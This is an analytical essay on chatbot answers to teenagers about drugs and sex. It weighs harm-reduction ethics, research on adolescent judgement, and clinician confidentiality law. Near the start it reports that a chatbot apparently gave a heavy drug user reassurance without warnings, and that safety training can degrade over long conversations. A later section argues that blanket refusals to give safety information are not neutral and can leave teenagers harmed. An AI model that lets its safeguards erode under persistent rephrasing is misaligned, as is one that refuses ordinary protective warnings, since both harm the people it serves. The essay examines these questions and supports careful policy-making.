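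The logs can't show why ChatGPT changed. The family blames the new model, but Nelson also had a long history with the chatbot, which could draw on his earlier conversations. He often rephrased his questions or demanded a direct answer. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Any of these could have contributed, and each would need a different remedy.

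No one can know what Nelson would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently. He was using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression, and he might have taken the same combination after reading a forum or without asking anyone. He might have remembered a clear warning from 2023, or forgotten it by 2025. His mother believes that ChatGPT gave him a false sense of security. That is plausible because he repeatedly checked with it before or while taking drugs, but the logs record only what he typed.

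One case also can't show how common such deaths are, or whether chatbots' answers about drugs do more harm than good. A death can lead to a lawsuit and months of news coverage, but if a chatbot's warning persuades a teenager not to mix two drugs, probably nobody else hears about it. Because Nelson was an adult with a long history of drug use, his case is also a poor guide to a curious 14-year-old asking for the first time.

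## Is it wrong to help a minor do something risky more safely?

Some people object to helping a minor take drugs more safely on moral rather than practical grounds. In an essay against supervised injection sites, the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2019) complains that supporters compare the effects of different policies and treat the morality of the act as secondary. The philosopher John Kleinig, who is broadly sympathetic to harm reduction, accepts part of this complaint. He argues in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (2008) that the approach can't be morally neutral, because people have to decide what counts as a harm and how much each harm matters. In a debate about giving teenagers condoms, for example, one person may worry most about unwanted pregnancy and another about premarital sex or the loss of parental authority.

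### Complicity

The complicity argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A 16-year-old who takes ecstasy does something wrong or harmful.
2. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrongful or harmful act shares responsibility for it.
3. Telling the 16-year-old how to make the drug less dangerous contributes to the act.
4. Whoever gives the advice therefore shares responsibility for the drug use.

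The second step is too broad, since it would also condemn a bus driver who guessed where the 16-year-old was going. Catholic moral theology has a more careful version. It forbids formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's intention, but a serious enough reason can justify material cooperation, which means contributing without sharing that intention. Sulmasy (2012), a doctor and ethicist, applies this distinction to syringes in *Catholic Participation in Needle- and Syringe-Exchange Programs for Injection-Drug Users*.

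Sulmasy tells the two apart by asking how the helper would react if the act never took place. The staff of a needle exchange would be delighted if every local drug user entered treatment instead, so they don't intend for anyone to inject drugs.

The same test separates safety information from facilitation. A warning about mixing ecstasy and cocaine achieves its purpose even if the 16-year-old stays sober, while an hour-by-hour plan for a night of drug use is useful only if they take the drugs. A chatbot may not have intentions of its own, but the test can apply to the company that decides which replies to allow.

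Material cooperation still needs a justification. Sulmasy considers whether the help is essential to the act, how close it is to the act, whether it does enough good and whether it leads other people into wrongdoing. He concludes that needle exchange is justified. He distinguishes handing out syringes from running a room where people inject, which is closer to the act. Similarly, a general warning a week before a party is more distant than ten hours of messages with someone who is taking drugs, as in Sam Nelson's case. Telling someone to call an ambulance doesn't help anyone take a drug, so closeness doesn't count against it.

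Sulmasy compares harm reduction to a parent who disapproves of motorcycles but buys a helmet for a son or daughter who rides one. In his example the child is over 18, so the parent can't forbid riding. The age matters because the parent of a 14-year-old can take away the keys, and buying a helmet instead would look like giving up.

Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, distinguishes two grounds for harm reduction, that a ban can't be enforced and that reasonable people disagree about the activity. Reasonable people may disagree about a 17-year-old who has sex or wants a piercing, but hardly anyone thinks a 13-year-old should take ecstasy. The case for harm reduction when a young teenager uses drugs therefore rests almost entirely on whether anyone can stop it. A chatbot can't take the pills away, even by refusing to answer, but it can encourage the teenager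 to tell an adult who could.

### Condoning

While running for president in 2000, George W. Bush opposed needle exchanges and said that children deserved a "clear, unmixed message" about right and wrong choices. The Christian Institute's *'Harm reduction' philosophy is un-Christian* similarly objects that young people now learn how to have "safer sex" and take drugs "safely" when they need strong moral guidance.

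One version of this objection is that teenagers will take safety information as permission, so more of them will go ahead. Sulmasy discusses this under the theological term "scandal", which means behaviour that leads someone else to do wrong. He finds it far-fetched that a church-run needle exchange would have this effect. He has treated hundreds of people addicted to injected heroin or cocaine and can't recall one whose drug use depended on the Church's opinions.

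That is not very reassuring about chatbots, because a curious 14-year-old has no settled habit and may care what a chatbot seems to approve of. The alcohol trials are better evidence, since none found that lessons in safer drinking led more pupils to drink. Heward and colleagues call the risk theoretical for adolescents and opioids but say it deserves rigorous study.

The other version of the objection is that explaining how to do something wrong less dangerously treats it as acceptable, and that adults shouldn't do this even if nobody acts on the message. The usual reply is that the meaning of advice depends on what accompanies it. A parent who says "Don't drink tonight, but if you do, ring me and I'll collect you" hasn't approved of drinking. The objection is therefore stronger against a chatbot that gives only safety information than against one that also advises against the activity.

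This objection is harder to answer for those supporters of harm reduction who prefer to express no view on the activity. A worried parent could reasonably take neutrality about a 14-year-old's drug use as approval. Kleinig reports that many supporters do deny condoning the activity. They generally concede that a large increase in it would count against a programme even if total harm fell. This concession goes beyond the expected-harm condition, under which only the total matters. The concession is easier to accept for minors than for adults, because most people want fewer 14-year-olds to use drugs whether or not anyone gets hurt.

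Advice against an activity can also keep a teenager from taking in the safety information. Kleinig thinks harm reduction programmes may encourage people to stop, as long as they don't drive away the people they are meant to help. A sentence or two of disapproval probably won't drive a teenager away, but a lecture might make them stop reading before they reach the warning about chest pain.

### Paternalism and the right to an open future

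Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Kleinig notes that we are generally reluctant to do this to adults, who can decide which risks are worth taking. Most people accept much more paternalism toward minors. A shop won't sell vodka to a 15-year-old, even if she makes a good case for it. If adults may limit a minor's dangerous choices, and withholding information limits those choices, then it seems adults may withhold that information.

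The claim that withholding information limits the choice is the argument's weak point, because a chatbot that refuses to give a warning leaves the option open, unlike a shop that refuses to sell vodka. And since paternalism is justified by the child's own good, children's need for protection can't justify a rule that leaves them worse off.

Paternalism supports refusing to write a dosing plan for a 15-year-old, even if an adult were entitled to one. It also supports warning a teenager who doesn't want to be warned. Nelson, as an adult, asked not to hear about the dangers. If a minor asked the same, a chatbot would have even more reason to mention them anyway.

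The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave paternalism towards children a more specific aim, which was to protect what he called their right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an essay on his theory, explains that adults hold some rights in trust for children until the children are old enough to use them. Injuring a baby's legs, for instance, violates the right to walk that the child would have had later. Adults have to protect these rights partly against the children themselves.

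Feinberg's idea gives adults a reason to discourage a boy from taking steroids, which could stunt his growth, and to make sure a girl who wants a tattoo understands that it is hard to remove. It also supports safety information when discouragement fails. Death closes off even more possible futures than addiction can, so an adult who can't stop a teenager from using drugs should still try to prevent a fatal overdose. The argument is strongest for warnings about permanent damage and gives much less support to tips for avoiding a hangover.

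Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that this right doesn't exist, and that the justified claims people make in its name can rest on the child's interests or on less disputed rights. Even without the right, a teenager's interest in staying alive is enough to support warning them about an overdose.

### Parental authority and evolving capacities

Parents usually know their child far better than a company does, and they are legally and morally responsible for the child's welfare. Some people therefore argue that guidance about sex and drugs belongs to parents, and that a chatbot that offers it takes over part of their role, often without their knowledge.

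Research gives this argument some support. Heward and colleagues cite evidence that adolescents who feel their parents keep track of them use drugs less, and that treatment involving the family works well. They also acknowledge that emphasizing adolescents' autonomy and privacy can leave parents feeling powerless.

Health measures that bypass parents can also fail politically. Kleinig gives the example of Texas, where the governor ordered in 2007 that girls entering sixth grade, aged 11 or 12, must have the HPV vaccine, and the state legislature voted 135 to 2 to bar compulsory vaccination until 2011. Kleinig thinks the measure might have succeeded if it had not disregarded the moral views of the time, and notes that Virginia's compulsory programme let parents opt out.

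The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises parental authority but limits it. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide their children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". These capacities are the understanding and sense of responsibility that children gain as they grow up. In *General comment No. 20* (2016), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says parents should gradually replace direction with reminders, and eventually with discussion between equals.

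Parents' authority under Article 5 therefore shrinks as the child matures, and its purpose is to help children exercise their own rights. Children still need protection as they become more independent, and the committee wants adults to balance protection and independence by considering the level of risk, the potential for exploitation and the child's experience. It adds that competence may develop faster in one field than in another, so a 15-year-old may be ready to decide about an ear piercing but not about steroids. Gillick competence in English law similarly depends on the particular child and treatment.

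The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds governments, not companies, and the United States hasn't ratified it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out. For an American chatbot company, the convention is a moral guide rather than a legal duty.

Parental authority is a better reason for a chatbot to hold back when the answer depends partly on a family's values, as it does when a teenager asks whether to have sex at 16. A chatbot that told a religious teenager that waiting was old-fashioned would be interfering with their upbringing. But no one's values affect whether a collapsed friend needs an ambulance, and nearly all parents would presumably want their child to know.

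Refusing also does little to restore the parents' role. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and a refusal wouldn't have informed their parents. A chatbot can support parents more directly by helping a teenager work out how to raise a subject with them, if that is safe.

### Thirteen and seventeen

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) provide some of the best evidence on how judgement changes with age. For *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, they tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States.

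The researchers measured two kinds of development. One was cognitive capacity, the ability to reason and compare options, which they tested with tasks such as repeating numbers backwards and listing as many words as possible in a minute. The other was psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint and resistance to pressure from friends. They measured this with a gambling game, questions about peer influence, and choices between a small reward now and a larger one later.

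Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. The cognitive pattern appeared in every country except Jordan, but psychosocial maturity varied much more, with no clear age trend in Jordan or Kenya. They recommend a legal age boundary of about 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another at 18 or later for decisions in which those things are likely to impair judgement.

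The study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, and it recruited them all in cities. Its results are also averages, so some 13-year-olds reason better than some 17-year-olds.

Still, the results support treating 13- and 17-year-olds differently. A 17-year-old who calmly asks about contraception can probably weigh the options about as well as an adult, so a chatbot can give a full comparison. A 13-year-old's reasoning is still developing quickly. Blakemore (2026), in *The developing adolescent brain*, also reports that when 12- to 14-year-olds judged how risky something was, other teenagers' opinions influenced them more than adults' did, while at 15 to 18 the two had equal influence. A 13-year-old may therefore need a shorter, firmer answer and more encouragement to involve an adult, though both need the same emergency advice.

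Thirteen-year-olds can reason well in the right conditions. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* reports that children from about 11 were comparable to adults in deciding whether to take part in research. But children asked to join a study typically have someone to explain the choice, time to think and a chance to discuss it with their parents. A chatbot can explain the choice and suggest waiting, but it can't replace the parents.

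### A calm question and a question at a party

Icenogle's participants took their tests individually, so the study measured their judgement under social pressure only indirectly. Blakemore describes a driving simulation that tested it directly. Adolescents took about as many risks as adults when alone, but only adolescents took more when friends were present. In another experiment, 14-year-olds took fewer risks with their mother present than alone.

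*A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* combined 79 reports covering more than 9,500 participants. The average effect of peers was 0.47, moderate on the scale used earlier for D.A.R.E. Information about what peers did or approved of seemed especially influential. The experiments included both helpful and risky behaviour, so friends can also influence each other for the better.

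At a party, a 17-year-old loses much of their advantage in judgement over a 13-year-old. They may fully understand the danger and still accept a pill because refusing could mean being left out. Blakemore argues that this can be a rational response to the social risk of refusing, not just a failure of self-control. A chatbot's reply at that moment should require as little judgement as possible, so a balanced discussion of the risks would be a poor choice. The chatbot can instead tell the teenager to take nothing more, stay with someone sober and call an ambulance if particular symptoms appear.

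A teenager may ask an AI on Thursday, while calm, about a party on Saturday. They may understand the advice but struggle to follow it among friends, so the conversation is a chance to settle some decisions in advance, such as which friend will stay sober and how everyone will get home.

Teenagers aren't always calm when they're alone, either. Blakemore's team left 16- to 19-year-olds alone in a room for three to four hours. When they had no online contact, they became lonelier and quicker to pursue rewards. A chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that a teenager writing alone is thinking clearly.

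### Abstinence first, with other advice as well

Heward and colleagues draw on similar research to describe the adolescent brain as more sensitive to excitement and friends, and more vulnerable to addiction, than an adult's. They conclude that abstaining from all substances is best for adolescents, that limited use is better than regular use, and that treatment is better than harm reduction alone. But they don't want clinicians to make treatment a condition of receiving naloxone or clean syringes.

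They also insist that harm reduction must not be the only message adolescents receive. Teenagers might draw the wrong conclusion if health services paid only to prevent the worst outcomes and not to discourage drug use. They are more permissive on autonomy, and ask whether it makes sense to deny a young person the choice of treatment or harm reduction when that person has already chosen to use drugs.

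This position answers much of the condoning objection without leaving teenagers uninformed, and it suits the 16-year-old's question well. But it was written for American clinicians and is mainly about opioids, so parts of it don't transfer easily. "Limited use is better than regular use" is true on average, but a teenager could hear it as permission, and one counterfeit pill containing fentanyl can kill. A little extreme dieting isn't a sensible goal for someone with anorexia, and the argument about brain development doesn't help decide whether a 17-year-old should have sex.

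A clinician can discuss prevention at one appointment and overdose at the next, but a chatbot may get only one question. If the teenager is to get both the advice to abstain and the safety information, the chatbot has to include them in the same reply. In an emergency, though, the advice to abstain can wait until the ambulance has arrived.

### Is refusing morally neutral?

Most people accept that someone who can prevent grave harm with little sacrifice, and without doing anything wrong, ought to do so. Adding a warning to a reply costs a company almost nothing, and the complicity and condoning arguments do not show that a plain warning is wrong when it comes with advice to abstain. The duty is weaker when the information could itself cause serious harm, as details about self-injury could.

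Teenagers also have a claim to know what may happen to their own bodies. Section III of the International Guidelines on Human Rights and Drug Policy, *Obligations Arising from the Human Rights of Particular Groups*, recognises children's right to accurate and objective information about drugs and their harms. Under the guidelines, governments should also ensure that young people who use drugs can get health information and counselling without a parent's consent.

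IDPC's *Harm Reduction is a requirement of the UN Convention* (2012) notes that the same convention that protects children's rights also requires governments to protect children from illegal drugs. A right to information about harm therefore isn't a right to a dosing plan. The guidelines also recognise a right to protection from harmful misinformation, so a confident but wrong answer can be as bad for a teenager as a refusal.

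Someone might reply that refusing at least does no harm. If a chatbot writes a dosing plan and the teenager dies, the company has contributed to the death, whereas if the chatbot refuses and the teenager dies from mixing two drugs, the company has only failed to prevent it. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and this is a good reason to be especially strict about facilitation.

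But it doesn't make refusal neutral. A company writes its rules in advance for millions of conversations, and it can foresee that some teenagers it refuses will go ahead without a warning they asked for. Heward and colleagues make the same point about health services, writing that "inaction is leading to actual harm" through infections and deaths.

Sulmasy's test of intention gives the same result whether a company answers or refuses. A company that answers would be glad if the teenager stayed sober, and a company that refuses would be glad if the teenager came to no harm. In both cases, any injury also depends on the teenager's own decision. Good intentions therefore can't settle which policy is better, and each company needs a serious enough reason to accept the harm it can foresee. Keeping details of self-injury from someone who might use them is such a reason, but avoiding a bad headline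 is not.

A company whose chatbot readily answers other health questions will find it hard to claim that a question about avoiding an overdose is not its responsibility. It could argue that it is like a passer-by, who has less duty to rescue a swimmer than a lifeguard has, because a general chatbot isn't a doctor and its makers may never have promised medical care. But unlike a passer-by, the company invites people to ask its chatbot about almost anything.

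## What do clinicians keep confidential from parents, and what does it achieve?

Doctors and nurses often don't tell parents what teenagers say about sex, drugs and mood, unless someone is in serious danger or the law requires disclosure. Teenagers say they are more willing to seek care when it is confidential, though few studies have measured whether they do. Several US states have recently given parents more control over their children's care and more access to medical records, which limits how much confidentiality doctors there can promise.

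### A typical visit

Suppose the 16-year-old wondering about ecstasy and cocaine goes to a routine check-up with a parent. The doctor talks to them both, then asks the parent to wait outside. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) recommends time alone with adolescents at every visit, and the academy's *Adolescent Confidentiality and Privacy* cites guidelines that start the practice in early adolescence. If the doctor asks every time, parents have less reason to take the request as a sign of trouble.

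Under conditional confidentiality, a doctor promises a teenager privacy and explains the exceptions before asking anything sensitive. The doctor might say, "I won't tell your parents what we talk about unless I think you or someone else is in serious danger, or someone is hurting you. If that happens, I'll try to talk to you first."

Many doctors then ask questions from a checklist called HEADSS (home, education, activities, drugs, sexuality and suicide). It starts with the easier subjects, so the teenager has a few minutes to get used to the doctor before the harder ones. If the 16-year-old mentions the party, the doctor can ask whether they have taken either drug before, whether they take any medicine and who will be with them. The doctor's advice depends on honest answers, and a teenager who expects a parent to hear them may not answer truthfully.

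At the end, the doctor encourages the 16-year-old to tell a parent and may offer to help start the conversation. Under the academy's policy, paediatricians should do this even when the law doesn't require it, but only as far as the adolescent finds acceptable.

Many visits leave out some of these steps. *Lessons Learned with a Triad of Stakeholder Advisory Boards*, a paper on designing a programme to improve such visits, cites an analysis in which only 40% of US adolescents had spent time alone with the clinician at their last visit. The share was lower among those who were poorer, uninsured or Latino. *Confidentiality matters!*, a study of adolescent boys' views of primary care, reports that adolescents in Europe get private time in 20–35% of medical visits and an explanation of confidentiality in 40–67%. A chatbot that tells a teenager to see a doctor may therefore be sending them to an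 appointment where a parent stays in the room.

### When doctors break the promise

Doctors largely have to judge for themselves what counts as "serious". A doctor might keep a 16-year-old's plan to try ecstasy private but tell the parents of a 13-year-old who takes opioids alone. The academy puts the patient's health first and accepts that protecting it may mean breaking confidentiality where the law allows or requires disclosure.

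Professionals who break a child's confidentiality may tell a child protection agency rather than a parent. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, tells professionals that they must always share child protection concerns with the relevant agencies, even if the child asks them not to. If a parent is the abuser, there may be strong reason not to tell that parent what the child said.

American states add their own exceptions, so a promise of confidentiality that is accurate in one state could be false in another. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Minors' Access to STI Testing and Treatment* (2026), a doctor in Iowa must tell a minor's guardians about a positive HIV test, and a doctor in Massachusetts must tell them if the minor's "life or limb" is in danger.

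Young patients seem to accept exceptions to confidentiality for extreme danger. Kafka, Kothgassner and Felnhofer (2024), in *A Matter of Trust*, interviewed 11 patients aged 7 to 15 at a hospital day clinic in Vienna, and almost all understood why a therapist might have to report something like suicidal thoughts. They were much less forgiving of other disclosures. Some learned of a breach when a parent repeated something they had told only the therapist, and they responded by telling therapists less.

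One child told a therapist things that were hard to say to their parents, knowing that the therapist would pass them on, and saved the real secrets for another therapist. Another patient assumed that any drug use would "be passed on immediately". A teenager who believes this won't mention taking a pill, even to a doctor who would have kept it private, so it helps if the doctor specifically mentions drug use when explaining confidentiality. Kafka and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation during treatment, since patients easily forget a brief one at the start.

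### Gillick and the Fraser guidelines

The English rules come from a dispute over contraception. Government guidance issued in 1980 let doctors prescribe it to girls under 16 without their parents' knowledge in exceptional cases. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985). Five of the nine judges who heard the case sided with her.

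Lord Scarman, one of the majority, held that parents' right to decide on treatment for a child under 16 ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the doctor proposes. Lawyers now call this level of understanding Gillick competence. Whether a child has it depends partly on the decision, and Scarman set a high standard for contraception. A girl would have to understand how the pill works, the effect on her relationship with her parents, the emotional impact of pregnancy and the health risks of having sex at her age. A 1969 law had already let 16- and 17-year-olds consent to medical treatment.

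Lord Fraser gave doctors a more practical test. Under what became known as the Fraser guidelines, a doctor can give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' knowledge if all five of these conditions hold:

1. She will understand the advice.
2. The doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them.
3. She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
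4. Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
5. Her best interests require the doctor to go ahead without her parents' consent.

The third and fourth conditions closely resemble the argument for harm reduction. The third covers the determined askers from the earlier example, and the fourth concerns what would happen to them after a refusal. Fraser expected doctors to consider whether a girl would realistically follow advice to abstain, and he took seriously the government's warning that without confidentiality, some girls would not seek any professional advice. But his test requires more than a fall in expected harm, because the doctor must first try to involve the parents.

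Fraser thought parents were the best judges of a child's welfare in "the overwhelming majority of cases", and that doctors should very rarely advise a girl about contraception without her parents' knowledge. He expected the medical profession to discipline doctors who ignored parents for convenience. The judges trusted doctors with this discretion partly because the profession could punish those who abused it.

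### Minor consent laws in the United States

Each US state has its own minor consent laws, rather than a single standard like Gillick. These laws let people below the age of majority agree to particular kinds of care. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports access to contraception and abortion, traces their growth partly to Supreme Court rulings on minors' privacy. Lawmakers also recognised that many minors wouldn't seek care if they had to tell their parents.

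The laws are most consistent on sexually transmitted infections. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2026) found that at the end of 2024, the District of Columbia and every state except South Carolina had laws letting minors consent to some care for these infections. That includes Idaho, although a newer law there has probably overridden the old one. The laws differ in what they cover, and only 20 of those states included preventive services and only eight included counselling.

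Contraception varies much more, as Felix, Sobel and Salganicoff (2025), in *Minors' Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services*, show.

| State law on contraception for minors, August 2025 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Any minor can consent | 24, plus the District of Columbia |
| Some minors can consent, for example above a certain age | 12 |
| No explicit law | 9 |
| A parent must consent, except for products sold without a prescription | 5 |

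Clinics funded by Title X, a federal family planning programme, generally offer minors confidential contraception even in states that otherwise require a parent's consent. Texas is an exception because a federal appeals court ruled that the state's consent law applies in those clinics too.

According to the academy, states typically let minors consent to counselling and testing for drug problems, but the minimum age varies. A chatbot that told every American teenager "you can see a doctor without your parents knowing" would therefore be wrong for some of them.

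Being able to consent to treatment doesn't guarantee that a teenager's parents won't find out about it. Felix and colleagues point out that insurers usually send a statement of the care provided to the policyholder, who is typically a parent. Some states also let doctors tell parents if the doctor thinks doing so is in the minor's interests.

Parents can also find out through medical records. The federal HIPAA privacy rule generally gives parents access to a child's records. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025) lists three main exceptions. A parent has no automatic right to records of care that the child could lawfully consent to alone, care that a court ordered, or care that the parent agreed to keep confidential. A clinician can also withhold records after deciding that the child may be a victim of abuse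 or that giving a parent access could endanger the child.

Even if a doctor promises to keep a conversation about ecstasy private, a parent may therefore be able to ask to see the notes, especially if the subject came up during ordinary care. One remedy is to ask parents at an early visit to agree to confidential conversations, since the rule makes an exception when they do.

### New laws on parental access

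Idaho sharply tightened its rules in 2024 with an act that required a parent's consent for nearly all health care for minors, gave parents access to records and let them sue over violations, according to a University of Idaho (2026) presentation. East Idaho News' *Local lawmaker brings draft bill to address issues* reports that the act probably invalidated older laws that let teenagers consent to some care.

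The act also affected victims of sexual assault. Before it, anyone aged 14 or over could consent to a forensic examination. According to East Idaho News' *Idaho's parental consent law prohibits minors from accessing rape kit exams*, nurses then needed a parent's consent because the only exception was for preventing death or imminent, irreparable injury. Amendments to the act took effect on 31 March 2026. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *Changes to Idaho's Minor Consent Law*, says they address many of the concerns, but parental consent remains the general rule.

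Felix and colleagues report that a 2024 Tennessee law gave parents the right to make medical decisions for their children but preserved existing minor consent laws, including one on birth control. Public clinics nevertheless stopped giving minors birth control without a parent's consent when the law took effect in July, and didn't resume until September, after officials had clarified the exception.

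Alabama raised the age at which minors can consent to most care from 14 to 16 in October 2025. The state medical board's notice, *Medical Age of Consent in Alabama Raised Effective Oct. 1* (ALBME, 2025), says younger teenagers can still consent to care for sexually transmitted infections, drug problems and emergencies. But it lists only two grounds for denying parents access to a child's health information: a court order and an investigation of the parent for a crime against the child. A 15-year-old may therefore be able to get treated for chlamydia without a parent's permission but be unable to keep the treatment confidential from the parent.

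Other proposals have had mixed success. In June 2026, Michigan's House of Representatives voted 61 to 46 for a bill to expand parents' access to their minor children's medical records (Hope, 2026, *House votes for parental access to medical records of minor children*). In November, Washington State's voters rejected an initiative to give parents more rights to students' medical and mental health records (KIRO 7, 2026, *WA midterm elections 2026*).

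In December 2025, HHS sent a letter making parents' access to their children's records an enforcement priority and threatening fines. The letter did not change the law, as the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* notes, but it gives clinics a reason to be cautious about withholding anything from parents.

Much of this confidentiality now depends on software. Another federal law requires clinics to give patients, including teenagers, easy access to their electronic records. If a parent also uses the teenager's account, a test result could appear on the parent's phone before anyone has discussed it with the teenager. In a policy statement on electronic records, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) calls on clinics, insurers, policymakers and software companies to work together to protect sensitive information.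 It also suggests that paediatricians explain adolescents' confidentiality rights to parents.

In its letter, HHS addresses the same problem from the parents' side, telling clinics to change default settings that wrongly block parents' access. To protect both confidentiality and parents' access, a system would have to hide a 16-year-old's test for an infection, where state law allows it, while still showing the parent the X-ray of a broken wrist.

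### What teenagers say they would do

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues tested the effect of a doctor's promise of confidentiality. They randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

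| What the doctor on the recording promised | Would return for another visit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Conditional confidentiality | 62% |
| Unconditional confidentiality | 72% |

The conditional promise achieved about half the gain of the unconditional one. A simple comparison of the first two rows doesn't quite rule out chance, so the trial is weaker evidence for the conditional promise, which doctors can honestly make, than for the unconditional one. Doctors who promised complete secrecy would sometimes have to break their word, and the Viennese interviews suggest that patients would then tell them less.

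Promises also raised the share of students willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, from 39% with no promise to 46.5% with either kind. Because the second figure combines the two kinds of promise, it doesn't show how much the exceptions deterred students. More than half were still unwilling after a promise, so whether teenagers talk depends on more than a promise of privacy.

*Confidentiality in health care* (1993), an earlier survey of 1,295 students at three Massachusetts high schools, found that 25% said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among students with a regular source of care, 86% would go to their usual doctor with a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with a question about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private.

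Two later studies asked girls about a law that would require clinics to tell parents. In *Effect of mandatory parental notification* (2002), Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 of Wisconsin's Planned Parenthood clinics, which provide contraception and other sexual health care. 59% of the girls said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they had been prescribed contraceptives.

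That total included 11% who would delay or stop care for infections, even though the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. These girls may have missed the distinction or not trusted it. As with the Tennessee clinics, a rule about one kind of care could affect care it didn't cover.

In a larger survey published in 2005, Jones and colleagues questioned 1,526 girls under 18 at publicly funded family planning clinics in 33 states. According to MDedge's *Study: Parental Notification Laws May Lead to More Teen Pregnancies*, about 60% said their parents already knew they used the clinic. If the law required clinics to tell parents, most said they would keep coming or switch to an over-the-counter method such as condoms. But 18% said they would use no contraception or rely on withdrawal or timing, and about 1% said their only response would be to stop having sex.

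In terms of the earlier formula, the law would hardly reduce the number of girls having sex, but it would make sex riskier for nearly a fifth of them. The 59% in Wisconsin sounds more alarming partly because it counts every girl who would give up or delay any service, including those who might still have used condoms.

All of these figures are teenagers' predictions about their own behavior, which can be wrong. A girl who says she would never return might come back when she needed treatment, especially if her parents reacted better than she feared. The two clinic surveys reached only girls who had already come to a clinic, so they missed those too worried about how their parents would react to make a first visit.

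### What teenagers did

*Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* (Leichliter, Copen and Dittus, 2017) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It uses US national survey data from 2013 to 2015. Among 15- to 17-year-olds who had had sexual contact, 22.6% said they would sometimes avoid sexual or reproductive health care because their parents might find out. This is another stated intention, but respondents also reported what care they had received.

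Among girls and women aged 15 to 25, 17.1% of those with this worry had been tested for chlamydia in the past year, compared with 38.7% of those without it. Time alone with a clinician was linked to more care. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, 71.1% of those who had time alone said a clinician had asked about their sexual risks, compared with 36.6% of the others. Among girls that age, 34.0% of those who had time alone had been tested for chlamydia, compared with 14.9% of the others. Boys showed no clear difference in testing.

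Leichliter and colleagues warn that the data can't show what caused these differences. Privacy may have led girls to ask for tests, but girls who came for a test were probably more likely to see the clinician alone. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to offer private time could separate the two explanations.

Even a large effect on testing wouldn't show that confidentiality makes teenagers safer in general. To benefit, a teenager has to turn up, tell the truth, get useful help and act on it, and the evidence mostly concerns the first two steps. The last two are fairly dependable for chlamydia, because antibiotics cure it, but less so for drugs, because the doctor may have only advice to offer and the teenager has to remember it at a party.

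### The case for telling parents

Supporters of the new access laws argue partly from parental authority. Joseph Aragona, who sponsored the Michigan bill, says parents need medical information to meet their responsibility for their children's care. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, welcomed Idaho's law in *Idaho governor signs bill safeguarding parental rights, medical decision making* (2024), saying parents "love and know their child best".

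There is also a practical argument for telling parents. A doctor may see a healthy teenager for half an hour a year, but a parent may know about a relative's heart condition, notice a change in mood over several weeks, or find the teenager struggling to breathe at night. A parent who doesn't know about the teenager's drug use may mistake the troubled breathing for ordinary sleep.

Supporters also question whether younger teenagers are ready to decide alone. *Alabama House passes bill raising medical age of consent to 16* (Barrett, 2025) reports that one argument for Alabama's law was that 14-year-olds' brains are not fully formed. Icenogle's findings give this some support, but they are a much weaker reason to limit what a calm 17-year-old can decide.

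Concerned Women for America, a conservative group, dismissed the Jones study as biased because its researchers worked for the Guttmacher Institute, which was then affiliated with Planned Parenthood. That is a reason to want independent studies, but the government's survey also found that many teenagers worried about their parents finding out.

These critics could make a better argument from the girls' reasons for secrecy. The reasons MDedge lists are mainly embarrassment, fear of disappointing their parents and a wish to take responsibility for their own health, and danger at home isn't among them. Many of these parents might have helped if they had known, so a confidential visit can postpone a conversation that would have gone well.

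The danger is real for other teenagers. Felix and colleagues mention those who fear abuse, live in unstable homes or are in foster care. A law that requires clinics to tell every parent can't easily distinguish these teenagers from the embarrassed ones, but a doctor who has spent time alone with a patient might be able to.

*Lessons Learned with a Triad of Stakeholder Advisory Boards* cites studies in which most parents considered that private time important, and it describes mothers as instrumental in getting adolescents to use confidential care. The disagreement is about teenagers who still refuse to tell their parents after a doctor has encouraged them to.

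For those teenagers, the case for telling a parent is stronger when the problem needs daily attention. A girl can take a course of antibiotics for chlamydia without her parents' help, but recovery from an eating disorder or opioid addiction is much harder to manage alone, and family treatment can help. If the danger isn't immediate, a doctor can keep the problem confidential for now, see the teenager again soon and work out with them how to tell a parent.

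## Could a chatbot offer teenagers the confidentiality a clinician does?

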